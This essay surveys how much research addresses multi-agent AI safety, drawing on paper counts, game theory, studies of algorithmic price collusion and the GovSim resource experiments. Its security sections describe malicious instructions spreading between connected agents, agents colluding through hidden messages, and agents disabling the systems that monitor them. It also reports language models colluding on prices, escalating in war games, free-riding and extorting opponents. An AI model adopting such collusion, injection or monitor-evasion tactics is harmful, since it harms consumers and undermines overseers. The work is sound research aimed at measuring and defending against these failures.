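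Other commenters doubted that such counts are much use. Ryan Greenblatt, who led the main paper on controlling untrusted AIs, wrote that counting papers "isn't going to be a good strategy" and guessed that research outside the companies had contributed more to safety. Stein-Perlman also called the method crude because it ignores how good the papers are. Ignoring quality is a serious problem when comparing what companies have achieved, but it matters less when judging neglect, which is about how much effort an area gets. Even for effort, paper counts are only a rough guide.

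Another commenter, Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if researchers outside the companies had published more than 90 papers on unlearning alone in the same period. Delaney and colleagues found two from the companies. If Cirstea's guess is roughly right, a category can have very few papers from the leading companies and many from other researchers, so we can't extend Delaney and colleagues' count of zero to the whole field.

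### What companies stand to gain

Companies don't publish all of their safety research, so Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company would gain from each kind of work. They considered three motives: a better reputation, compliance with regulation, and more useful products.

Reputation and regulation give companies weak incentives to work on multi-agent safety, for a reason close to the one Critch gave in 2020. When harm comes from the interaction of several companies' systems, it may be unclear whom to blame, so preventing it does less for a company's reputation. The same uncertainty makes effective rules hard to write, and companies have less reason to do research that no rule requires.

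The work may also need rival developers to test their systems together, which could raise antitrust concerns or make companies nervous about their trade secrets. Delaney and colleagues didn't think these obstacles were decisive, because the law often lets competitors cooperate for the public good, for example on technical standards, and several leading AI companies already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for joint work on safety.

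Usefulness pulls the other way. As companies put more agents into the world, customers will want ones that deal well with other agents.

The three motives suggest that only part of the field is neglected. A company that runs a team of its own agents loses money when they get in each other's way, so it has good reason to study miscoordination. It has less reason to study multi-principal systems, where its agent may serve its own user well while harming strangers. In the restaurant example, the maker of Anna's assistant could sell a product that books every table in town and leave Ben to deal with the problem.

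Delaney and colleagues concluded that three kinds of research might progress slowly without money or effort from outside the companies: multi-agent safety, model organisms of misalignment, and safety by design. They hedged the forecast for multi-agent safety because they expected the subject to become more relevant as companies built agents. They also took it as a sign of interest that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind sat on the Cooperative AI Foundation's board. But they said the difficulty of assigning blame "might remain".

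The other empty category, research on controlling untrusted AIs, shows how quickly a count of zero can go out of date. It also had little commercial appeal, and one LessWrong commenter asked why it wasn't on the list of areas likely to progress slowly. Delaney and colleagues had argued that companies would take it up if outsiders showed it was promising. By late 2025, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had teams for it, according to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). The review lists no multi-agent team among either company's safety teams.

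### Counts of the wider field

Strauss and colleagues searched more broadly than Delaney's team. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 1,178 of them, or 12.5%, as safety and reliability research. One of their eight categories, "Multi-Agent and Agentic Safety", seems to cover papers about interacting agents.

This category covers the safety of single agents acting on their own as well as coordination problems and conflicts between agents, so its total could at best set an upper limit on multi-agent work. Strauss and colleagues don't discuss a total for it, and their charts leave out figures for the smallest categories. They remark that research on the safety of agents was "notably absent" among the companies, despite a boom in applications. This agrees with the earlier count of zero, but the two findings aren't independent, because Strauss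 and colleagues took part of their data on Anthropic and OpenAI from Delaney's team.

The 2025 shallow review is the closest thing to a field-wide count of multi-agent safety work. Arb Research, a research consultancy, compiles the review each year by sorting papers and blog posts into research agendas, which are groups of work with similar aims or methods. The 2025 edition covers the year to the end of November and has about 800 links. For the first time, it includes a section called "Multi-agent first", which lists 62 outputs across six agendas. At least three works appear there twice, but the section still makes up 7% to 8% of the links.

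The count of 62 outputs overstates the amount of work on interacting AI agents, because the section also covers ways of fitting AI to human institutions and of respecting people's differing values. One output, for example, is a study of whether AI can model how people make moral decisions about allocating kidneys. Only two of the six agendas are plainly about AI systems that interact. One develops theory, mostly from game theory, and the other develops tools for testing and auditing groups of agents. Each has 12 listed outputs, so together they make up 24 of the 800 links, or 3%.

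The table compares them with some of the other agendas. Arb Research also estimated how many full-time equivalents work on each agenda, counting two half-time researchers as one.

| Research agenda | Outputs listed | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | 34 | 100+ |
| Unlearning | 18 | 10–50 |
| Activation engineering (steering a model by altering its internal state) | 15 | 20–100 |
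| Tools for aligning multiple AIs | 12 | 10–15 |
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | 12 | 10 |
| Situational awareness evaluations (tests of what models know about themselves and their surroundings) | 11 | 30–70 |
| Natural abstractions (a theory of how minds form concepts) | 10 | 1–10 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | 5 | 10–100 |
| Scientist AI (powerful systems that predict but don't act) | 2 | 1–10 |

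The review divides the field into about 70 agendas with an average of 11 or 12 links each, so the theory and tools agendas are both of ordinary size despite the 3% share. They have far fewer people than capability evaluations, but probably more than several other theoretical programmes. Multi-agent safety is clearly neglected relative to evaluations but not relative to natural abstractions, so anyone who calls it neglected relative to other safety research needs to say which research they mean.

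The review also lists some relevant papers in other sections. A paper on language-model agents in "morally charged social dilemmas" is under capability evaluations, and one on jointly training agents to collaborate for safety is under Meta. Counting a handful of papers like these would raise the 3% by perhaps a percentage point.

Arb Research acknowledges that its reviewers aren't specialists in most of the subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry. It warns in its *Methodology* that omitting a paper or researcher is not strong evidence against their relevance. The same page gives the number of included links as about 700 in one place and about 800 in another, so the share is 3.4% or 3%, depending on the count used.

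The reviews also can't show whether multi-agent work is growing. The number of links rose by more than 160%, from about 300 in 2024 to about 800 in 2025, while the reviewers think the field grows by around 20% a year. Most of the rise must therefore come from the reviewers having "looked harder". The new section may reflect a surge of multi-agent research or just better headings, since the reviewers reorganised the whole list that year.

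All of these shares, except those in the table's last column, are based on counts of papers and posts. Counting people can give different shares, because a paper may take one student a summer or a large team a year. Hammond and colleagues' taxonomy counts as one output but has 44 authors, most of whom presumably spend much of their time on other work.

The estimates for the theory and tools agendas add up to 20 to 25 full-time equivalents. Some people may be counted twice, since seven of the nine researchers that Arb Research names under tools also appear under theory. Stephen McAleese estimates in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) that about 600 full-time equivalents work on technical AI safety and another 489, at 45 organisations, do non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. Work on interacting agents would then account for 3% to 4% of the technical workforce.

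However, the two estimates are hard to reconcile. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents work, "in some sense", on just one broad approach, the routine adjustment of models' behaviour by the companies that make them. If McAleese had counted all of them, his total would be much higher and the multi-agent share lower. His figures may also miss some multi-agent work, because they include a catch-all category for research that is hard to place, and a group that combines game theory with language models could easily end up there.

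Still, the available figures for the field in 2025 agree fairly well. Around 3% of the listed work and at most about 4% of the people deal with interacting AI systems under the name of AI safety. That amounts to a couple of dozen full-time researchers, very few for a subject that covers collusion, conflict and attacks spreading between agents. Hammond and his co-authors have good reason to call it understudied in that sense.

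The figures are much less informative about researchers who don't call their work AI safety. To find papers on arXiv, Arb Research searched titles and abstracts for "AI safety", "AI alignment" and "steerability", and separately collected everything by about 120 known safety researchers. The reviewers also went through forum posts, newsletters and conference pages, but work by an economist or game theorist on how learning algorithms come to collude would be included mainly by chance if its author never called it safety.

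## Do game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning already cover it?

For decades, researchers have studied how artificial agents compete, bargain and cooperate, mostly without calling it safety. Much of this work belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, or to multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL). Some work in these two large fields would be relevant enough to include in a broad count of multi-agent safety research, but most of it has nothing to do with preventing harm.

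### The size of these literatures

The largest conference in the field is the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS), which held its 25th edition in Cyprus in May 2026. It received 1,842 abstracts, reviewed 1,359 submissions, and accepted 338 full papers and 193 extended abstracts, according to IFAAMAS's *Welcome Message from the Chairs* (2026). Those 531 papers are equal to about two-thirds of the roughly 800 links that Arb Research listed for all of technical AI safety in a year. Submissions were about 50% higher than at any earlier edition, according to Cyprus Conferences' *AAMAS 2026* (2026).

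The conference chairs also give approximate submission figures for eleven areas, totaling 1,541. Learning and adaptation had 385, game theory and economics 285, and a new area for generative and agentic AI 191. None of the eleven has "safety" in its name. The closest is probably "coordination, organizations, institutions, norms, and ethics", which had 53, or just over 3%. These figures show how the field divides itself up, but they don't measure the amount of safety work, because a paper on harm could have gone to any of the areas.

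The multiagent systems category on arXiv gives a second measure. Its monthly listings include papers whose main category is something else, such as robotics. They grew from 92 entries in October 2020 (*Multiagent Systems*, 2020) to 120 in November 2024 (*Multiagent Systems*, 2024), then more than doubled to 274 in October 2025 (*Multiagent Systems*, 2025). At the October 2025 rate, the category would list about 3,300 papers a year. The current rate may be higher, since *Multiagent Systems* (2026) shows 115 entries over five listing days to 3 June 2026, or 23 a day, compared with about 12 per weekday in October 2025.

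Teams of language-model agents probably account for much of the recent growth. *Designing LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering Tasks* (Cai et al., 2025) found 106 papers up to November 2024 that introduced such teams for software engineering alone. For the narrower task of generating code, *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (2026) found no studies from 2022 and 11 from 2023. Such counts depend on which terms researchers use at the time. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) warns that a search for "agentic AI" misses earlier work on language-model agents, because few people used the term before late 2023. A broad term can instead include too much. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* gives about 23,000 English-language articles on "autonomy" for 2019–2024, but that total includes self-driving technology.

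Titles give a rough idea of how much of this work concerns harm. The first 50 titles in each of the listings for October 2025, early June 2026 and the first half of January 2026 make a sample of 150 (*Multiagent Systems* (2026)). About 11 of them clearly refer to a harm that arises when learning or language-model agents interact, or to getting such agents to cooperate. Examples are *Audit the Whisper*, on detecting hidden collusion between language models, and *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Another 13 or so might qualify, such as papers on conformity or trust among agents. Most of the rest are on topics such as planning paths for robots, diagnosing patients and designing circuits. The word "safety" in a title is a poor guide, since *R3R* has it but is about how moving agents avoid collisions.

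Eleven of the 150 papers (7%) looked relevant, or 16% with the doubtful cases included. If 7% held for a whole year at the October 2025 rate, the category would contain about 240 relevant papers, ten times the 24 outputs that Arb Research listed under its two agendas on interacting AI systems. Another reader would sort the titles differently, some of the papers would prove irrelevant on a closer look, and the first 50 entries contain few of the papers cross-listed from other fields. Even if half of the 240 were irrelevant, the count would still be several times Arb's.

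### Why independent learners end up defecting

In the restaurant example, Anna's and Ben's assistants could sustain cooperation if they met every week and each would permanently punish the other for defecting. But learning agents first have to learn to do this, and simple ones usually don't.

A small model shows why. Suppose Ben's assistant holds just one table with probability *q* each week. Anna's assistant reciprocates: if Ben's held one table last week, hers does the same this week with probability *r*, and otherwise it grabs as many as it can. With the payoffs from the earlier example, the weekly averages over the long run are:

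- Anna: 1 + 4*q* − *rq* − *rq*²
- Ben: 1 − *q* + 4*rq* − *rq*²

A simple learner adjusts its own behaviour to raise its own average, and treats the other side's behaviour as fixed. For Anna's assistant, the slope of the average with respect to *r* is −*q*(1 + *q*), which is negative whenever Ben's assistant cooperates at all. Reciprocating lowers Anna's average, so her assistant learns to do less of it. For Ben's assistant, the slope with respect to *q* is 4*r* − 1 − 2*rq*, which is positive if Anna's assistant reciprocates enough, but always negative once *r* falls below a quarter. If both start at one half, Ben's assistant at first becomes more cooperative. Then Anna's assistant stops rewarding cooperation, Ben's learns to grab, and both users end up with 1 point a week instead of 3.

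Anna's assistant went wrong by ignoring its effect on what Ben's assistant learned. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster et al., 2017) proposed a learning rule, LOLA, that takes this effect into account. A LOLA agent changes its behavior in the way that would serve it best after the other agent's next learning step. This is called opponent shaping, because the agent steers how its opponent learns.

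In the restaurant model, the rule adds *η*(4 − *r* − 2*rq*)(4 − 2*q*) to the slope for Anna's assistant. The three factors are the size of Ben's learning step (*η*), how much Anna gains when Ben's assistant cooperates more, and how much extra reciprocity strengthens the incentive for Ben's assistant to cooperate. When *r* and *q* are both one half, the old slope is −0.75 and the new term is 9*η*, so Anna's assistant learns to reciprocate more instead of less if *η* is larger than about 0.083. Real agents have many parameters, so the last two factors, which are slopes, become a vector and a matrix. If *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the two agents' average rewards and *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are their parameters, the extra term is *η*[∇<sub>*θ*₂</sub>*V*₁]ᵀ∇<sub>*θ*₁</sub>∇<sub>*θ*₂</sub>*V*₂.

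Foerster and colleagues tested the rule in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Pairs of simple learners ended up defecting, while pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, in which each agent copies the other's last move. LOLA also earned the highest return against a range of other learning algorithms.

Each LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is a simple learner, which is false when the opponent also uses LOLA, and later researchers spent years trying to fix this flaw. *COLA* (Willi et al., 2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return, and proposes a method meant to make the two agents' assumptions consistent. *LOQA* (2024) describes other successors, including one that mixes LOLA with a more stable rule to get stronger guarantees that learning will converge.

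Opponent shaping is close to what multi-agent safety needs, because it can help agents that maximize only their own rewards escape mutual defection. But LOLA, an opponent-shaping algorithm, also succeeds against other algorithms, so an agent can use it to steer other agents for its own benefit. Whether that reduces harm depends on the game and on which other agents also use opponent shaping.

### What Melting Pot measures

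Agents trained together can adapt to one another's behavior and then fail with unfamiliar agents. Melting Pot, which DeepMind released in 2021, tests for this with more than 80 scenarios on subjects such as social dilemmas, reciprocity and resource sharing (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*).

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou and colleagues, 2022) tests "social generalization", the ability to handle new social situations with both familiar and unfamiliar individuals. Researchers first train a population of agents in a game, called a substrate, so that the agents learn its physical rules. They then put some of these agents, the "focal population", into a scenario that may include unfamiliar partners, and measure how much reward the focal agents earn. Leibo and colleagues tested standard MARL algorithms in such scenarios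 and found weaknesses that training performance had not revealed.

This matters for multi-principal systems, where an agent will constantly meet others that its developer did not build. But a high score doesn't prove that an agent is safe. The score is the focal agents' own reward, so an agent could do well in some scenarios by exploiting a trusting partner. Low scores in a social dilemma are better evidence, because they can show that agents failed to cooperate even though they would all have gained from it.

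Other researchers can also use the games without the part that is relevant to safety. *CoDreamer* (2024) introduces a method that lets agents communicate while each learns a model of its surroundings. The method beat a standard algorithm on four Melting Pot games, but every agent received the same reward (the sum of all their individual rewards), and the tests left out the scenarios with unfamiliar partners. This was a reasonable way to test communication. A search for papers that use Melting Pot would include this one, even though a shared reward removes any conflict of interest between the agents.

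### Pricing algorithms that learn to collude

Some of the clearest evidence of harm comes from economics. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two algorithms repeatedly set prices for competing products. The algorithms used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of each action's value in each situation. Each could choose from 15 prices and remembered only the prices both had charged in the previous period. They couldn't send each other messages and had no instructions to collude.

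In the basic version, each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price, at which neither seller could gain by changing its price alone, was about 1.47, and a monopolist would have charged about 1.92. Calvano and colleagues measured collusion by how far profits rose from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

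A value of 0% means full competition and 100% means a perfect cartel. Across a wide range of learning and experimentation rates, the algorithms averaged between 70% and 90%. In one representative setting, the average was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

High prices alone could mean that the algorithms had failed to learn to compete. To check, Calvano and colleagues forced one of the trained algorithms to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to their earlier high prices. Human cartels deter cheating in the same way, and the algorithms had learned to do it by trial and error.

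The main doubt was about speed. The algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn this, in a simulated market where costs and demand never changed, and a real company wouldn't tolerate that much bad pricing. Language models largely remove this objection because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in a similar market for 300 periods. Each copy was told to maximise long-run profit and saw the recent history of prices and sales, along with its own earlier notes. Prices settled above the competitive level.

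The wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices. Prices were lower when the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales than when they left it out, though still above the competitive level. The models' written plans also mentioned avoiding a price war, and the researchers found evidence that this concern contributed to the high prices. A seller could therefore end up colluding because of a harmless-looking phrase in its instructions.

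The rise in margins at German petrol stations, which Hammond and colleagues used as a case study, suggests that the effect isn't limited to simulations. But petrol stations don't publish their software, so nobody can link the behaviour in that market to a particular algorithm the way Calvano and colleagues could. Researchers have since studied more than prices. *Colosseum* (2026), which is about auditing groups of agents for collusion, cites studies of language models that divide markets between them or pass hidden messages, and a study of how to adapt society's existing defences against collusion to AI.

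### Language models that share a resource

The GovSim experiments of Piatti and colleagues test a different failure, in which agents use up a resource they all depend on. In the fishing version, five language-model agents share a lake that starts with 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch and then talk about it. The remaining fish double before the next month, up to the lake's limit of 100 tonnes. The stock collapses if it falls below 5 tonnes, and a run succeeds if the stock lasts 12 months without collapsing.

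If each agent catches 10 tonnes, 50 are left and the lake fills up again. If one agent takes 20 while the others take 10, only 40 are left, so the next month starts with 80 tonnes and the safe catch falls to 8 each. The greedy agent is 10 tonnes ahead, and all five share the loss. Most of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested emptied the lake well before the simulation ended. Agents did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone did the same, which suggests that they had failed partly because they hadn't worked out what would happen to the group.

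More capable models may not cooperate better. A follow-up study, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025), had language models play a public goods game, in which each player decides how much to contribute to a common pot that benefits everyone. Players could also choose to join an institution that lets members punish or reward one another. Some ordinary language models kept up high levels of cooperation. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 series, often contributed little while benefiting from what others put in. A player who is better at working out the consequences of a move is also better at noticing that they can gain by free-riding.

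*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) made the shared-resource problem more realistic. Its agents have to learn from what happens when they harvest, monitor others or punish them, because they aren't shown a formula that links each action to a reward. They can also copy the strategies of more successful neighbours. The researchers varied whether the resource was plentiful or scarce and whether the agents started out selfish or altruistic, and found that some models consistently sustained cooperation better than others. AAMAS accepted the paper for its 2026 conference, so at least some of this work now appears in the older field's main venue.

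By 2026, researchers were also building tests more explicitly linked to safety. *Accepted Papers* (2026), from the ICLR 2026 Workshop on Multi-Agent Learning and Generative AI, lists *GT-HarmBench*, a benchmark of AI safety risks based on game theory, and *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*. As the second title suggests, a system can be more effective but less aligned, so results on performance can't stand in for results on safety. The workshop also accepted performance work, such as a system for speeding up the software that runs on AI chips.

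### Six papers and the relevance test

The six papers below are judged against the three conditions for the broad count. The last, *MAS-GPT* (2025), trains a language model to design a team of agents for whatever task a user describes.

| Paper | Learning or language-model agents | Harm from their interaction | Way to measure or reduce it | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | Yes, Q-learning | Buyers pay too much | Measures collusive profit | Yes |
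| Foerster and colleagues | Yes, MARL | Both sides defect and lose | Changes the learning rule | Yes |
| Leibo and colleagues | Yes, MARL | Agents fail to cooperate with strangers | Scores them in new social situations | Yes, in part |
| *Colosseum* | Yes, language models | Members of a team collude | Audits the team for it | Yes |
| *CoDreamer* | Yes, MARL | None | None | No |
| *MAS-GPT* | Yes, language models | None | None | No |

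The economics paper passes most easily, although it is the one that a search limited to AI safety would have been least likely to find. LOLA passes only if mutual defection between simulated players counts as a harm. It does under Hammond and colleagues' broad definition of conflict, but someone who wanted evidence of harm to people outside the simulation would reject the paper. Melting Pot passes "in part" because only some of its scenarios are social dilemmas.

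The two papers that failed aren't bad papers. *MAS-GPT* compares its system with more than ten alternatives on nine benchmarks and reports that it outperforms them all. A company could well find this paper more useful than any in the top half of the table. But it measures how well teams of agents do their tasks, and a team that does its task well can still harm outsiders.

These six papers show how the test works. They were chosen to include every type, so they aren't evidence of how common each type is. The rough sorting of titles is better evidence, and it suggests that papers like the last two far outnumber the others.

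### Do the results apply to language-model agents from different companies?

An airline's booking agent might negotiate with a traveller's assistant, with the two running on models from different companies. Would decades of work on small trained agents help the negotiation go well?

LOLA itself would be hard to use. In its basic form, an agent needs its opponent's parameters to calculate how the opponent will learn, as Willi and colleagues explain, and companies rarely share the parameters of their best models with rivals. Foerster and colleagues anticipated this and had a version in which each agent estimates the other's policy by observing it, according to *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022). A deeper problem is that LOLA assumes the opponent changes its parameters a little after each round, whereas most language models keep the same parameters throughout a conversation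 and adapt only through the text they are given. The nearest equivalent to the opponent's learning step is a company retraining its model months later, after thousands of encounters with many different agents.

A second problem would remain even if every company used the same cooperative method. Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious cooperative outcome, many negotiations have several, and the parties disagree about which is fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) argues that learning methods designed to produce cooperation can fail in such games. One pair of agents may learn to maximise the total benefit while another learns to divide it equally. Each pair does well on its own, but agents from different pairs can fail to reach agreement. In the paper's experiments, agents that could switch between norms did better, but some failures remained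 because an agent that gives way easily is easy to exploit. The airline and the traveller's assistant are in this position, since different companies trained them and either side could see its own idea of a fair price as the reasonable one.

The reasoning about incentives carries over better. It doesn't depend on how an agent works, so it still applies to a dilemma between two language models. Melting Pot's method also carries over, at least in principle, because researchers could use another company's models as the unfamiliar partners.

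The pricing studies are the best available test of whether findings about Q-learners carry over to language models, since researchers have run similar markets with both. Prices rose above the competitive level in both cases, but the agents may have got there differently. Q-learners discovered punishment through hundreds of thousands of periods of trial and error, while GPT-4's training data already included descriptions of price wars. A remedy that works on one may therefore fail on the other. A regulator could limit collusion between Q-learners by restricting how they learn, for example by hiding competitors' past prices during training, but that would do little about a language model that already has that knowledge when it enters the market. Rewording the prompt could only affect the language model, because Q-learners don't use prompts.

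These experiments provide little evidence about multi-principal systems in which each side uses a different developer's model. The two sellers in the main GPT-4 experiment were copies of one model, and the main GovSim results also come from groups of identical models. Copies may coordinate more easily than different models do, because they tend to reason alike. If so, the results would overstate how likely different companies' agents are to collude, and could also overstate how easily they cooperate.

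### An old field with a different purpose

The people who say the field already exists have a good case. Hammond and colleagues themselves cite work from 2006 on failures that emerge only when several systems interact, although it wasn't about advanced AI. LOLA predates the cooperative AI agenda by three years. Two of the researchers behind Melting Pot, Joel Leibo and Alexander Vezhnevets, also co-wrote *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, which ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted in 2026. Anyone who starts work on multi-agent safety today can use the existing dilemmas, learning rules, tests and vocabulary, and a funder who ignored them would risk paying for the same work again.

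The opposite case is that most of the literature isn't aimed at safety. *A Survey on LLM-based Multi-Agent System* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) divides the uses of language-model teams into solving complex tasks, simulating particular scenarios and evaluating agents. Preventing harm isn't one of the three, although the last two can contribute to it. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) criticizes research on these teams for relying on "blind trial-and-error" and for failing to distinguish the benefits of working together from those of using more computing power. It proposes dividing a team's performance by that of a single agent with the same resources. If a team solved 80% of a set of problems and a single agent solved 75% (invented numbers), the ratio would be about 1.07, a gain of 7%. That is useful to know, but a team that colluded against its customers could score just as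 well.

Research on improving multi-agent performance probably covers miscoordination fairly well, because keeping agents on the same team from getting in each other's way both improves performance and reduces harm. It covers conflict less well, because researchers who give all the agents a single shared reward assume that the agents' goals don't conflict. It may even make collusion worse, since agents that communicate and predict one another better are better equipped to collude.

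The growth of these fields doesn't settle whether they already cover multi-agent safety. Critch predicted in 2020 that MARL would stop being neglected but its safety questions would remain so, and the category's growth since then fits the first half of his prediction. As for the second half, a few hundred relevant papers a year would be too many to say that hardly any work exists. But most would be about simple games, simulated markets or copies of a single model, and only a small share would study how different companies' agents treat one another.

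## Does agent-security research already cover it?

Little work in game theory or reinforcement learning deals with agents built by strangers, but computer security research starts from that situation. Security researchers assume that some of the people, programs and messages around a system are hostile, and ask what they could do to it. Companies also pay for security, which makes it a likely place to find multi-agent safety research under another name. Some agent-security research passes the relevance test, but most of it studies how to protect one agent at a time, usually from an attacker.

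### What can go wrong between connected agents

A travel agent built on a language model may read web pages, call other companies' software, hold its user's card details and bargain with an airline's agent. An attacker could try to exploit any of these connections.

The best-known problem is malicious instructions. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as the same kind of text, so it can mistake a sentence in a document or message for a request from its user. If it then repeats that sentence to other agents, they may make the same mistake.

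False identity is a second problem. According to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, most agents today use login details that belong to a person or a piece of software. If a user's agent passes a task to another agent, which passes part of it to a third, the records may show only the user's name, so nobody can tell which agent caused any damage. Malicious tools can also pose as trusted ones.

An agent that is who it claims to be may still not deserve trust, because an attacker may have taken it over. Trust can also cause harm without an attack. For example, an agent with access to private files might unintentionally reveal their contents in a summary it writes for an agent without that access.

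Finally, failures spread, and how far depends on the network as well as the agents. Suppose each compromised agent contacts *k* others, and each of those has a probability *p* of being compromised. On average, each compromised agent then compromises *kp* more. If *p* is 8% and *k* is 10, *kp* is 0.8, so the outbreak shrinks and reaches about 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents in total. If the same agents each contact 20 others, *kp* is 1.6, and the tenth round alone compromises about 110. (The numbers are invented, and the model ignores agents that receive the same message twice.) A developer who tests one agent can measure *p*, but *k* depends on where customers deploy it, so the developer can't tell from that test alone whether an outbreak would shrink or grow.

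This kind of growth explains how a single doctored image could reach up to a million agents in the experiment by Gu and colleagues. If the number of compromised agents doubles every round, it grows from one to about a million in 20 rounds.

### The agenda for multi-agent security

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call security in multi-agent systems "non-compositional", meaning that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. This is their main reason for treating multi-agent security as a separate field. They introduced the field at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023, then published an agenda for it in 2025 and revised that agenda in April 2026.

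They define the field as the study of security challenges in networks of two or more autonomous agents that make their own decisions and affect one another, either through messages or through a shared environment. It includes:

- threats that arise or grow through interaction
- ways to prevent, detect and govern those threats
- the trade-offs between security, performance and coordination
- the design of protocols and environments in which agents can deal with each other safely
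- the points where agents meet people and institutions.

The last item extends the field well beyond protecting software, to include cases such as a fraudulent email to an engineer who supervises agents.

According to the agenda, existing disciplines each have part of what the field needs. Cryptographers know how parties who distrust each other can compute a joint result, and how a network can reach agreement when some members lie, but their methods weren't designed for agents that converse freely in ordinary language. Network scientists model how failures spread, but not who might cause them deliberately. Game theorists have worked out how a defender should allocate guards against an attacker who adapts, and Los Angeles International Airport has used a system based on this work. Research on complex systems, distributed computing, multi-agent learning and AI governance contributes other parts.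 AI safety and AI security concentrate on single agents, and traditional cybersecurity has been slow to address threats that arise between agents.

Some of this work is well established. For example, Pita and colleagues described the airport system in a 2008 paper. Part of the remaining work is to adapt known methods to agents that talk, which may be difficult, but researchers wouldn't be starting from nothing.

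The agenda lists ten kinds of threat. Most involve an attacker, such as swarms of agents that overwhelm a target, or agents that disable the systems monitoring them. One, "conflict and social dilemmas", needs no attacker. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which language models controlled eight simulated nations. All five models tested showed some form of escalation, even when the scenario started neutral and peaceful options were available.

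Exploitation is another threat on the list, and the agenda's case study is M-FOS, an opponent-shaping algorithm that succeeded LOLA. M-FOS learns to steer other agents' learning without access to their parameters. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it scored higher than it would have under mutual cooperation, partly through a form of extortion.

### What protection costs

Most defences against malicious messages between agents give up some cooperation for some safety. At the extreme, agents that ignored one another would be safe from such messages but couldn't work together. Peigné and colleagues (2025), whose work the agenda summarises, studied this trade-off in a realistic simulation of agents doing chemical research while malicious instructions spread among them. Extra instructions and what they call "vaccines" both limited the spread but made the agents less efficient at working together.

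A 2024 test shows how much a defence can hinder agents' work. To stop agents from colluding through messages hidden in ordinary text, the defence reworded everything they wrote to each other. Teams of agents in a system called ChatDev tried to build five small programs, including a maze generator and a poker game, with ten attempts per program under each condition. The agenda gives these totals.

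| Messages between agents | Succeeded | Partly succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 15 | 19 | 16 |
| Reworded without regard to context | 4 | 16 | 30 |
| Reworded with regard to context | 3 | 14 | 33 |

Rewording cut the success rate from 30% to 8% or 6%, depending on the kind of rewording, and roughly doubled the failures. It also left some hidden channels open, so the teams lost most of their usefulness and still weren't fully protected. The fall from 15 successes is unlikely to be chance, but the difference between the two kinds of rewording is too small to be meaningful. Newer models might handle reworded messages better, so the loss may be smaller today.

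Better design can protect agents with much less loss of performance. CaMeL, a 2025 system that the agenda describes, splits an agent's work between two language models. One plans the task using only the user's request. The other reads untrusted material but can't use any tools. A separate program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against security rules before every action. CaMeL blocked nearly all the malicious instructions in a standard set of tests, and the agent did its tasks about as well as it did without CaMeL.

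Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say that protecting multi-agent infrastructure from malicious instructions is still an open problem. One difficulty is that CaMeL relies on a request that everyone involved can treat as trusted, but when a traveller's agent bargains with an airline's agent, each side has its own request.

Security goals can also conflict. Several governance proposals would give agents cryptographic keys to prove their identity, which would make impersonation harder. But the agenda warns that colluding agents could use the same infrastructure to protect secret communication. A regulator who wants both reliable identities and open communication may have to accept less reliable identities or less open communication.

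### How much of agent security is about interaction?

Research on the security of AI agents is growing fast, so even if only a small share of it covers interaction between agents, that could be a lot of work. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues write that the majority of recent surveys and frameworks "organize threats around the architecture of individual agents". They cite 14 works in this group and six that focus on what happens between agents, which would put the share at a rough 30%. They were looking for work close to their own, which probably raises the figure, but some of the 14 also touch on interaction. For example, a Microsoft list of 27 ways agents fail includes attacks that span several agents.

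They make a similar complaint about cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test one model on isolated tasks. Even tests of long attacks usually have a single agent in charge. They describe PEAR, a 2026 benchmark, as a notable exception. It tests attacks on the connection between an agent that plans and one that carries out the plan, though both agents are still part of one team.

Lists of priorities offer another check, because they show what security specialists want done next. *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025), written after a workshop organised by Schmidt Sciences, the research institute RAND and the security company Palo Alto Networks, proposes 38 actions under ten goals. Four are directly about relations between agents: verifying their identities, building trust between them, tracking their reputations and detecting collusion. A looser count could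 include five more, such as secure communication protocols and agents that hunt for rogue agents. Between 11% and 24% of the proposed actions therefore concern relations between agents.

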